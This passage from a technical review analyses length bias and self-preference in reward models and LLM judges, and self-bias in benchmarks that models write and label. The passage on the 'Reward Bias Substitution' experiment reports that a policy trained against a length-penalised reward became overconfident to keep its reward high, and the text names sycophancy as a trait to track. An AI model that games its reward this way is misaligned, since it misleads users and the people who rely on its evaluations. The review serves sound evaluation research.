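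### Length bias in current reward models

None of this rules out length bias. The older DeBERTa reward model that Fein and colleagues tested did no better than chance at choosing between correct and incorrect mathematics answers of ordinary length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was verbose. It must have been responding to the verbosity or to something that came with it.

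The design is close to a single rewrite, because only the verbose version was rewritten. Tidying should matter less than it does for Reddit posts, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote both versions, but expansion could still introduce repetition or a clumsy step. If expansion had only made the answers worse, every reward model sensitive to such damage should have scored them lower. That could explain why several newer models scored verbose answers lower, but not why the older one scored them higher. An easy check would be to have Llama condense the verbose answers and compare the results with the verbose versions.

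Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias without retraining. They averaged the reward model's final activations over verbose correct answers, subtracted the average over concise correct answers, and scaled the difference to a vector p of length 1. They then replaced each new response's activations h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the component along p before the last layer calculates the score. This narrowed the gap between verbose and concise answers in both the old and the new models without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. However, the vector contains every average difference between Llama's concise and expanded answers, which may include more than length.

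### Corrections that move the problem elsewhere

A correction can work on the test data and still have a bad effect in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model, and subtracted a penalty for each token:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × tokens / 100

With λ = 4, a 300-token response loses 12 points and a 100-token response loses 4. The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same as before training, so the penalty caused both changes.

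According to the paper, the policy could no longer raise its reward with longer answers, so it did so with more confident ones instead. The reward model probably did favor confidence. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the same Skywork model, and found that all five significantly preferred a plain wrong answer to the same answer with an expression of doubt in front. When they added doubt to the correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. But a simpler mechanism could also contribute. Expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a penalty on tokens discourages them directly, even if confidence has no effect on the reward model's score.

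Either way, the penalty would have passed a test of length bias alone. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves more generally that removing a bias, moving it to another feature and overcorrecting can all give identical results on a fixed test set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The difference appears only in text from a policy optimized against the corrected reward model. The paper surveys 30 published corrections, none of which came with the evidence needed to rule out both moving the bias and overcorrecting. It recommends testing a correction with at least two policies, under best-of-N selection or further training, and recording changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) alongside correctness.

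The OffsetBias model's penalty for complex language may be an early case of the same thing, since it appeared in a model built to remove other biases. Double rewriting measures one feature at a time, so it can reveal such a penalty only if a researcher thinks to test for it.

### How often the longest candidate wins

The experiments so far made text long or short on request. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examined length differences that arose without such a request. The paper introduces a set of expert-level prompts for training language models, with several candidate responses to each. By default, GPT-4o writes the prompts and all the candidate responses, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores the responses. The length analysis covers 5,000 prompts with five candidates each. The paper doesn't name the generator or reward model used for this analysis, but they were presumably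 the default ones.

The longest candidate had the highest score for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length were unrelated to score. With 5,000 prompts, the sampling error is about ±1.3 points. Chosen responses averaged 5,343 characters and rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. The correlation between length and score was 0.31.

Yin and colleagues conclude that length is not the dominant factor in the reward model's decisions. That is a fair reading, since a correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variance and the longest candidate lost more than two-thirds of the time. But the longest candidate still won about one and a half times as often as it would by chance, which is large enough to matter when training a policy on the winners.

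The 0.31 correlation pools responses to different prompts, but a reward model's scores are comparable only within a prompt, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies. If some topics receive both longer answers and higher scores, the pooled correlation would be positive even if length made no difference between candidates for the same prompt. The 30.8% figure does not have this problem. If length and score are jointly normal within each prompt, it corresponds to a correlation of just under 0.3. This is close to 0.31, so differences between prompts probably don't explain much of the pooled correlation.

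Any fixed bonus for GPT-4o's prose also cancels, because GPT-4o wrote all five candidates. It is unclear whether the longest candidates deserved to win. The prompts ask for a lot. One asks for the causes of eye twitching, then for relaxation techniques, dietary adjustments and medical treatments, and finally for when to consider surgery. A longer answer to a prompt like this may cover more of what the user requested, and even a perfect reward model would then choose the longest candidate more than 20% of the time.

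This could also explain why a longer candidate tends to win here even though several newer reward models score verbose mathematics answers lower. Both results would make sense if reward models reward coverage and penalize padding, since longer answers to broad questions tend to cover more, while extra length in an already complete solution tends to be padding. The Skywork scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. A test would need to count how many parts of each prompt the candidates address, and check whether the longest still wins more often than chance among candidates that address the same number.

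### Measuring length and content separately

If a reward model's score rises when GPT-4o lengthens an answer, the increase shows how that reward model responds to GPT-4o's way of lengthening. This is useful when the policy in training writes in a similar way. It does not prove that the reward model overvalues long answers, because the longer answer may be better. An unchanged score is just as ambiguous, because a reward for added content might offset a penalty for padding.

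The size of the effect is also hard to generalize from one data set to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* measures reliance on length as a coefficient in a regression of the score on length and other features, and emphasizes that this coefficient depends on both the reward model and the test data. For example, if a reward model added 1 point per 100 tokens up to 500 tokens and nothing after that, a test on responses of 100 to 400 tokens would find a strong length bias, while a test on responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens would find none. The known-answer experiment with film reviews dropped reviews longer than 512 tokens, and the ELI5 example above never exceeds about 120 words. Even the average response in the analysis by Yin and colleagues, at about 1,300 tokens, is near the bottom of the needle test's range.

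A better experiment for long responses would separate the effect of padding from the effect of added content. A researcher could list the facts in each of a set of 2,000-token answers, then rewrite each answer in three ways. A padded version would double the length without adding facts, an enriched version would double it with new facts that people had verified, and a rephrased version would keep the original length and facts but change the wording, so that every version had been rewritten once. The difference in score between the padded and rephrased versions would estimate the effect of length without content, and the difference between the enriched and padded versions would estimate the value of the content. Counting the original facts in each version afterwards would show whether any had been lost, which double rewriting does not check.

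The rewrites are cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. At the same prices, shortening an 8,000-token response to 4,000 tokens and lengthening it again would cost less than 10 cents. GPT-4o would be a poor choice here because it falls far short of long length targets, and making a generator extend its text to reach them may add the artefacts discussed with the needle test. Repeating the rewrites with a second, newer model would show how much of the estimated effect comes from the rewriter. If one model's padded answers lose points and the other's don't, the way the model pads is lowering the scores, not the number of tokens.

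## When the judge is also the author

In the length experiments, one model rewrote the responses and a separate reward model scored them. In many other tests, the judge and the generator are the same model or come from the same family. The judge may then show self-preference, which means rating its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants. Three experiments published between April 2024 and January 2026 measured self-preference in generative judges, and the two later ones attributed much of the measured effect to other causes.

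### Does a judge favour text because it recognises it?

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, by rewarding a style that it also writes in. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether recognition plays a part. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human-written summaries. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, picking the better summary in one task and the one it had written in the other. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities that the model gave to its own summary.

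GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy without special training. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. All three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human.

The researchers had no human ratings for the pairwise comparisons, so they argued indirectly. If two judges agree about quality, the probabilities they give to their own summaries should add up to 1. For example, if one gives its own summary 70%, the other should give its own 30%. The sums were above 1 for every pair of models.

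Unequal skill at judging can produce the same result. Suppose GPT-4's summaries are better than Llama 2's. GPT-4 gives its own summaries 0.8, while Llama 2 can't tell the difference and gives its own 0.5. The sum is 1.3, although neither model favours itself. Llama 2 did reverse its choice 89% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, so it was probably close to guessing on many pairs.

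Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 of the articles to pick out their own summaries. Both models' accuracy rose above 90%. Their self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, including on the news collection they had not trained on. As controls, the researchers fine-tuned other copies to compare length, vowel count or readability, to always answer "1", or to answer at random, and these copies showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference.

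The experiment shows that self-recognition and self-preference are correlated, but not that one causes the other, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in general, which pushes both measures away from 50%. The recognition training may also have taught the models to choose their own text whatever the question, because the correct answer was always their own summary and the format closely resembled that of the quality question.

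In a test with author labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever XSUM summary carried their own name, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. The swap had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or on Llama 2. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites two later studies of recognition without labels, which found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

### When the judge's answer really is better

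*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with verifiable answers to separate a judge's deserved preference for its own answers from bias. The tasks were mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

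The main analysis uses only pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. Models that solved more problems were better at picking the correct answer, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but they were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

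The 96.6% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a strong model's answer is usually the correct one in these pairs. Let p be the share of pairs in which Qwen's answer is correct, and t the share of those in which it votes for itself. The two published figures for mathematics then give:

0.966 = pt / (pt + 0.86 × (1 − p))

Since t can't be more than 1, p must be at least 0.96. A judge that always picked its own answer would therefore have been right at least 96% of the time. The calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over seven opponents, but it shows that Qwen could have done little better by judging the answers than by always picking its own.

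The 86% figure has the opposite problem, because it covers only questions that Qwen got wrong. A model that can't solve a problem may be unable to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote it. To attribute the figure to authorship, a researcher needs to know how often the same judge picks another model's wrong answer on the same questions.

### A baseline without the judge's own answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, made that comparison. Their method has five steps:

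1. Choose a question on which the judge's answer is worse than the answer of a second model, called the reference. For mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, an answer key or a set of tests determines this. For open-ended tasks, other language models do.
2. Have the judge compare the two answers in both orders, and record the average probability of a vote for its own.
3. Find a third model, called the proxy, whose answer to the same question is also worse than the reference's.
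4. Have the same judge compare the proxy's answer with the reference's, and record the average probability of a vote for the proxy.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first. If several proxies are available, use their average.

Both comparisons use the same question, judge and reference answer, so any difficulty the judge has with the question should affect both equally. A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. The table gives some of the results in per cent, with differences in percentage points.

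| Judge | Data set | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for proxies' worse answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

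Without the baseline, a researcher would count the entire 35.5% for Llama 3.1 8B as harmful self-preference. The baseline accounts for almost all of it, because the judge voted for other models' wrong answers just as often.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to four earlier experiments, including the two described above, with 37,448 evaluation pairs in total. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the effects lost statistical significance, leaving 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and data set with significant results.

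The average includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge favours other models' worse answers over its own. The published results average 89.6% if the four news-summary results are left out. Capping each reduction at 100% would lower that to about 85%, so the conclusion does not depend much on whether reductions are capped.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6% to uncertainty, citing their finding that a judge's votes were about as uncertain on a proxy's answer as on its own. But the baseline removes anything that does not depend on authorship, including confident mistakes. When Mistral 7B was the reference in mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 99.6% and the proxies' wrong answers 94.7%. These figures probably come from only a few questions, but they show that the judge was confidently wrong about both its own answers and the proxies'.

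### The bias that remains

The remaining self-preference averages about 5 percentage points outside the news summaries, but it is much larger for some of the strongest judges. On MMLU, it rises steadily with the size of the Qwen2.5 model, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Seven of the eleven judges still have a significant bias on MMLU, compared with two in mathematics. Some estimates are based on few examples, and the mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20.

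A judge might still prefer its own wrong answer for its content, since two models can make different mistakes on the same question. Roytburg and colleagues checked this using only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise, which suggests that some of the remaining preference comes from the explanation or style rather than the final answer.

The two studies disagree about whether reasoning before deciding is a remedy. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, especially those trained to reason at length. With the baseline, the other study found that reasoning helped some judges and hurt others. Qwen2.5-14B's difference in mathematics was −2.8 points without reasoning and 18.4 with it.

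The large negative results for news summaries need a separate explanation. A judge with no self-preference should have a difference near zero, but GPT-4 gave the proxies' summaries 23 points more than its own on XSUM. The proxies for GPT-4 were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer models. The method ensures that each proxy's summary was worse than the reference, but it doesn't control how much worse. If GPT-4's summaries were much worse than the reference and the proxies' were only slightly worse, GPT-4 would be right to give the proxies more votes, and the subtraction could hide a real self-preference. The retest therefore weakens the original claim about news summaries without showing that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

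### Which test pairs are at risk

In all three experiments, the two responses in each pair had different authors, so the results apply most directly to test sets that pool responses from several authors. When both responses have the same author, a judge's constant preference for or against that author affects both scores equally, so it doesn't change which response scores higher.

A judge's preference for its own family's writing can partly return if another model inserts the error, depending on how much text that model writes. Suppose a judge adds 0.8 points to a response written entirely by its own family, and the bonus is proportional to the family's share of the text. A 25-token error in a 1,000-token response then adds only 0.02 points. Having the same model insert harmless text in the chosen response, as in the Gemini pairs, removes this difference. The risk is greater if the second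 model rewrites the entire rejected response to include the error, because the two responses then effectively have different authors.

The preference may also depend on the wording rather than the author. Żatuchin cites a study in which judges gave higher scores to text that was predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it. Two responses from one generator can differ in predictability. A false sentence is often less predictable than the true one it replaces, so a judge might pass a planted-error test partly because it penalises surprising text. Such a judge could miss a falsehood that sounds familiar.

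A judge could score lower on natural errors from a related model than on those from another model, even if it has no preference for any author. In the mathematics and code parts of RM-Bench, every rejected response is a mistake that GPT-4o made without being told to. Models from one family probably tend to fail on the same questions, and the experiments above suggest that judges do badly on questions they can't answer. A test built from one model's mistakes may therefore contain an unusually large share of the questions that its relatives find hardest.

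### How a single generator can reverse a ranking

An example with invented numbers shows what happens if familiarity changes a judge's ability to detect errors. Judge P is from the same family as generator G, and judge Q is from the same family as generator H. Both responses in each pair come from the same generator. They differ in quality by 2 points, and the noise in the score difference is normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

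P registers 35% of the quality gap in unfamiliar text, and Q registers 45%. Each judge registers another 20 percentage points in text from its own family. G belongs to P's family, so P registers 55% of the gap in G's text, or 1.1 points, and ranks 86.4% of those pairs correctly.

| | Judge P | Judge Q | Better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs written by G | 86.4% | 81.6% | P |
| Pairs written by H | 75.8% | 90.3% | Q |
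| Average | 81.1% | 86.0% | Q |

On average, Q is the better judge by about 5 points. A researcher who used only G would conclude that P is better, also by about 5 points. More pairs from G would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong ranking.

In the table, accuracy is on average about 10 points higher when the judge and the generator are related, which is the familiarity effect. P is 5 points behind the other judge on average, but this effect puts it about 5 points ahead on responses from G and about 15 points behind on responses from H. If each judge is related to one of the generators, using a single generator can reverse the judges' ranking only when the familiarity effect is larger than the difference between their averages.

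Familiarity could also make errors harder to see. If it instead lowers the share of the gap that the related judge registers by 20 percentage points, P gets 62% and Q gets 82% on G's pairs, while P gets 76% and Q gets 69% on H's. H's pairs now give the misleading ranking, and the judge related to the generator is at a disadvantage.

### Estimates from crossed designs

To measure a familiarity effect, a researcher has to cross several judges with several generators. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment with this design by Laurito and colleagues (2025). Five models described products, research papers and films, and the same five models then chose between each description and a human-written one. Żatuchin modelled the share of choices in favour of the model's text as

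share = overall average + generator effect + judge effect + γ (only if the judge wrote the text)

The judges strongly preferred model-written text in general. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Across 21,828 valid choices, the judges had no detectable additional preference for their own text (γ = 1.9 percentage points, 95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

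If accuracy at detecting errors followed the same pattern, kinship alone could reverse the ranking of two judges only if their scores were within about 5 points. That is a large assumption, because the experiment measured preference and had no correct answers. Its five models also date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses a commercial interest in whether models share the same taste, through a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

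Judges and generators can interact even when they are not related. After accounting for all the terms in the statistical model, Żatuchin found that individual judge-generator combinations still varied by more than sampling error could explain. The extra standard deviation was 2.6 points for products, zero for papers and 5.9 points for films. At 5.9 points per combination, the gap between two judges on one generator's text would have a standard deviation of about 8 points. Some of the variation in the film data came from a judge that often gave invalid answers. Still, testing on a single generator's text could apparently favour one judge over another even without a family connection.

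Studies of family preference more often find a positive effect. Żatuchin puts it at between 3 and 12 points in several of them. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks in language models, found that judges were slightly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family, in a regression that controlled for how strict each judge was and how often each model's responses failed. The effect was too small to substantially change the comparison between the models that wrote the responses.

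### Sequence classifiers and their relatives

All of these studies tested generative judges. There is little evidence on sequence classifiers, although a classifier could inherit a preference for text written by the language model it is built on.

Malik and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They collected responses from eight models to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen models. Because the reward models use different scales, they converted the scores for each prompt into ranks. They then compared, for example, the average rank Tulu's responses got from Tulu-based reward models with the average rank they got from Llama-based and Qwen-based ones. Differences in quality between the eight models don't bias this comparison, since every group ranked the same text.

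Each group ranked responses from its own base model or that model's lineage higher than the other groups did. The difference was statistically significant, but Malik and colleagues call it slight and show its size only in charts. Converting the difference into a change in pairwise accuracy would also require knowing how close the scores were.

Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on the Skywork data did, whatever their base model. One possible reason is that the Tulu data includes responses from an earlier Tulu model, whose style the reward models may have learned to favour. Another is that developers used the same data to train later Tulu models, which may therefore write what these reward models learned to prefer.

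GPT-4o supplied the preference labels for the Tulu data, but the experiment does not separately test whether reward models trained on those labels favour GPT-4o's own text. None of the other studies cited here does either. This would be worth testing because GPT-4o often generates the responses in reward-model benchmarks.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that a base model has lasting effects on the reward models built on it. The researchers used reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Llama tended to rank words about achievement and ability higher, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves gave these words, even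 before any instruction training. It persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from both families on identical preference data.

This suggests why a reward model might favour responses from its own model family. A model assigns high probability to the text it writes, so a reward model that retains some of those probabilities might score that text higher. But Christian and colleagues studied the values that single words express, not authorship, so we can't tell from a preference for "freedom" over "love" whether a Llama-based reward model would favour an essay by Llama.

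Results for generative judges show that a preference can also pass through training data. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B wrote training responses for smaller "student" models and then judged those students. The paper compares the win rate a student got from its own teacher with the average of the win rates from its teacher and a rival's teacher. For students built on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the win rate from a student's own teacher was 23.6% above this average. A gap about this large would arise if a student won 62% of comparisons according to its teacher and 38% according to the other judge.

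The figure was close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama as the teachers, so the effect depends heavily on which models are involved. Li and colleagues also found that the effect grew with the share of the student's training data that came from the teacher. In reward-model tests, a generator from a different developer and model family may still be related to the judge if it trained on the judge's outputs.

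### Longer responses

None of the studies cited in this section reports testing self-preference on responses of more than 1,000 tokens. They used news summaries, solutions to short problems, brief descriptions and chat answers. Longer text contains more evidence of authorship, so self-preference could be stronger. If each part of a text gave an independent clue, GPT-4's 73.5% accuracy at recognising its own summaries would rise to about 99% for texts 16 times as long. Real clues overlap, so the increase would be smaller, and better recognition may not necessarily lead to a stronger preference.

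The familiarity effect could also grow when a judge has to find one wrong sentence among hundreds. A researcher could test this by repeating the four-cell comparison at 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, with two judges, one generator related to each judge, and matched pairs throughout.

By the earlier estimate, the needle test's longest responses are equivalent to about 260 independent pairs for each kind of error. At 80% accuracy, that many pairs in each cell would measure the familiarity effect to within about ±5 points. This is precise enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the invented example, but not one of 2 points.

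## Benchmarks that favour the model that wrote them

A model can also have an advantage on a test it wrote, even if it doesn't judge the answers. Two studies from 2025 measured this advantage in models that answer questions or translate texts, not in models that score long responses, so their results apply to reward models only by analogy. But the studies separate the effect of a model's labels from the effect of its writing, whereas tests of reward models usually combine the two.

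### How much a model gains on its own test

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write test questions with answers. Every model then took all seven tests and a human-made test of the same subject. Some tests are harder than others, so the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models:

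relative performance = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative performance on its own test − relative performance on the human-made test

For example, suppose the reference models average 60% on both tests. A model that scores 66% on its own test and 60% on the human-made test has relative performances of 1.1 and 1.0, so its self-bias is 0.1. The actual average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

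Some models did relatively worse on nearly all the generated tests than on the human-made one. Yuan and colleagues found statistical signs that these models had seen the human-made questions in training. That distorts the results for individual models but not the average. Each model's performance is measured relative to the mean of the same seven models, so the relative performances on any test average exactly 1, even if some models gained from training on it. The 0.103 therefore means that, on average, a model scored 10.3% above the group's mean on the test it wrote.

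### Why wrong labels matter most

Yuan and colleagues changed one part of a test at a time to find the source of the advantage. The table shows the effect of each part and, in brackets, its share of the sum of the three effects.

| Source of bias | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human-written questions with the model's own answers as labels | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
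| Question domain | The model's questions, which o3-mini rewords and labels | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Language style | Human-written questions and labels, but the model rewords the questions | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The three effects overlap, since their sum exceeds the total self-bias by a third in mathematics and by 19% in language understanding. The domain estimate also relies on o3-mini in place of human annotators. Still, the effect of wrong labels is more than three times as large as either of the others, so the ranking of the effects by size is probably right.

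When a label is wrong, models that answer correctly lose a point and models that make the same mistake gain one. The model that supplied the label is especially likely to make that mistake again. Suppose two models each pick the right answer, A, 60% of the time. When they are wrong, model 1 always picks B and model 2 always picks C. If model 1 supplies the label and then answers the question again independently, its answer matches the label 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Model 2's answer matches only when both pick A, which happens 36% of the time. Model 1 therefore scores 16 points higher, even though the two models are equally accurate.

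Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this. On average across a group of models, a model's expected accuracy is at least as high on labels it supplied itself as on labels from a randomly chosen member of the group. The gap grows as the models' answer probabilities differ more.

A benchmark labelled by one model can also favour other models from the same company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, marked the multiple-choice answers of 71 models against those of a single leading model. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the labeller, in some cases especially those from the labeller's company. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, which got no credit for a correct answer when the labeller was wrong. A reward model that is better than the labeller would lose credit in the same way.

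### What combining generators achieves

*SILENCER* reduces self-bias by using several generators. They pool their lists of topics and reword each other's questions, and each receives the others' answers before it produces its final labels. The method then merges their tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the merged test. Across three subjects and two ways of writing tests, the average self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-made ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

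The paper reports the separate steps for one of the two ways of writing tests. These are averages over the three subjects.

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with human-made test |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.104 | 0.71 |
| One generator, after exchanging topics, wording and answers | 0.082 | 0.74 |
| Several generators, equal weights | 0.016 | 0.83 |
| Several generators, adjusted weights | 0.007 | 0.86 |

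Merging the tests accounts for about 60% of the gain in correlation. Exchanging answers helped less than one might expect, given how much of the bias comes from labels. It raised the share of labels that o3-mini judged correct from 87.7% to only 89.2%, perhaps because the original generator still made the final decision on each label.

Merging works mainly by dilution. With seven equal contributors, each model wrote only a seventh of the questions, so its advantage on them hardly affects its total score. Dilution doesn't help when all the contributors make the same mistake, which is common. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

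Newer models show the same pattern when they judge responses. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. The judges averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The paper converts such a correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

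A majority vote of the three was 93.3% accurate, barely better than the average judge. Adding Gemini models and smaller open models raised the effective number to 3.8 but lowered the majority vote's accuracy to 91.5%.

This makes it less effective to clean labels by keeping only those on which two models agree, which is a common method. Malik and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o label factual responses and Claude 3.7 Sonnet check them, and dropped about 30% of the items because the two disagreed. Suppose two labellers each get 8% of pairs wrong, and only the pairs on which they agree are kept. Then 0.75% of the remaining labels are wrong if the labellers' errors are independent, but about 5% are wrong if the errors have a correlation of 0.56.

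However, the correlation of 0.56 may be too high, because when three accurate judges all disagree with the benchmark, the benchmark's label is sometimes wrong. Each judge made only about 32 errors on the 400 pairs, so a few wrong labels could raise the correlation considerably.

### Test writing without an answer key

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied tasks with no single correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. Each model then translated all the texts into English.

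The researchers varied who wrote the texts and who scored the translations, then ranked the three models on each text, with 1 as the best rank. A model's self-bias is its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a negative number means the model's own test favours it.

| Author of the texts | Scorer | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | MetricX-QE, an unrelated translation metric | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
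| People | The model | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| The model | The model | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Writing the texts gave each model some advantage even with an unrelated scorer. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and scoring compound, because the last row is more negative than the first for every model. But Gemini and GPT had less self-bias when they did both jobs than when they only scored. This comparison is loose because the texts in the second row came from a different source, but only Claude's numbers suggest that writing the test adds much to the bias from scoring it.

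When one model did both jobs, the winner depended on which model it was. These are the average ranks:

| Author and scorer | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked first on the test it wrote, and Claude ranked last on both of the others. These rankings exaggerate each model's self-bias, because the other two tests also favour the models that wrote them, which lowers its rank on those tests.

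Xu and colleagues suggest that the texts favour the models that wrote them because they are repetitive in model-specific ways. Each model's texts on different topics resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts (89 of 400) degenerated, meaning that at least ten four-word sequences recurred, compared with 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times, then left the repetition out of its English translation.

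Such repairs can explain little of the bias. Based on the published percentages, Gemini's translations removed the repetition from about 12 of its 89 degenerate texts, GPT's from 8 and Claude's from 5. A difference of a few texts in 400 hardly affects an average rank. Less extreme repetition may matter more. The bias from test writing was smaller for all three models when the researchers kept only the 50 most varied texts from each set of 200 than when they kept only the 50 least varied.

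All of these figures come from languages in which the models write poorly. When the models wrote texts in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was at most 0.15 in either direction. For translation from Chinese, nearly every score was close to the maximum, which left little room to detect bias.

The researchers also had the models write and score chat prompts in the style of Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They used no user votes. In English, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini (−0.018) and Claude (0.005), but −0.205 for GPT. In Bemba, it was −0.385 for Gemini, −0.180 for Claude and −0.218 for GPT. The paper describes self-bias as near zero in English and Korean, but GPT's was about the same in all three languages, so good command of a language doesn't always remove the bias.

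### What carries over to reward models

The closest parallel to the label effect is a judge tested on labels from its own model family. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and two judges both have a true accuracy of 80%. On the mislabelled pairs, the judge from the labeller's family makes the same mistake as the labeller 70% of the time, and the unrelated judge does so 30% of the time. The first judge's measured accuracy is then 84% and the second's is 76%.

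Long-form RewardBench could favour GPT-4o and Gemini, which supplied most of its labels. But GPT-4o did poorly on it, so supplying labels doesn't guarantee a good result. A sequence classifier can also be favoured if it was trained on labels from the same models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists GPT-4o among the models that labelled its training data, so the classifiers in that series may have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes. Tests with planted errors or answer keys largely avoid the problem, because their labels don't depend on a model's opinion of the finished responses.

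The style result applies less directly to reward models. Yuan and colleagues measured whether a model answers questions better when it has reworded them itself. A reward model reads finished responses, and two responses from the same generator are similar in style. The repetition that Xu and colleagues found may be more relevant. Models used narrow, recognisable patterns when they wrote in languages they handled poorly, and the same might happen when a model has to write far more than it normally would, though neither study tested this.

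A partial test with judges found an effect in the opposite direction. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. They built a second set the same way with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The labels came from answer keys, and a judge had to pick the correct answer reliably when the order of the two answers changed.

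| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude's pairs |
|---|---|---|
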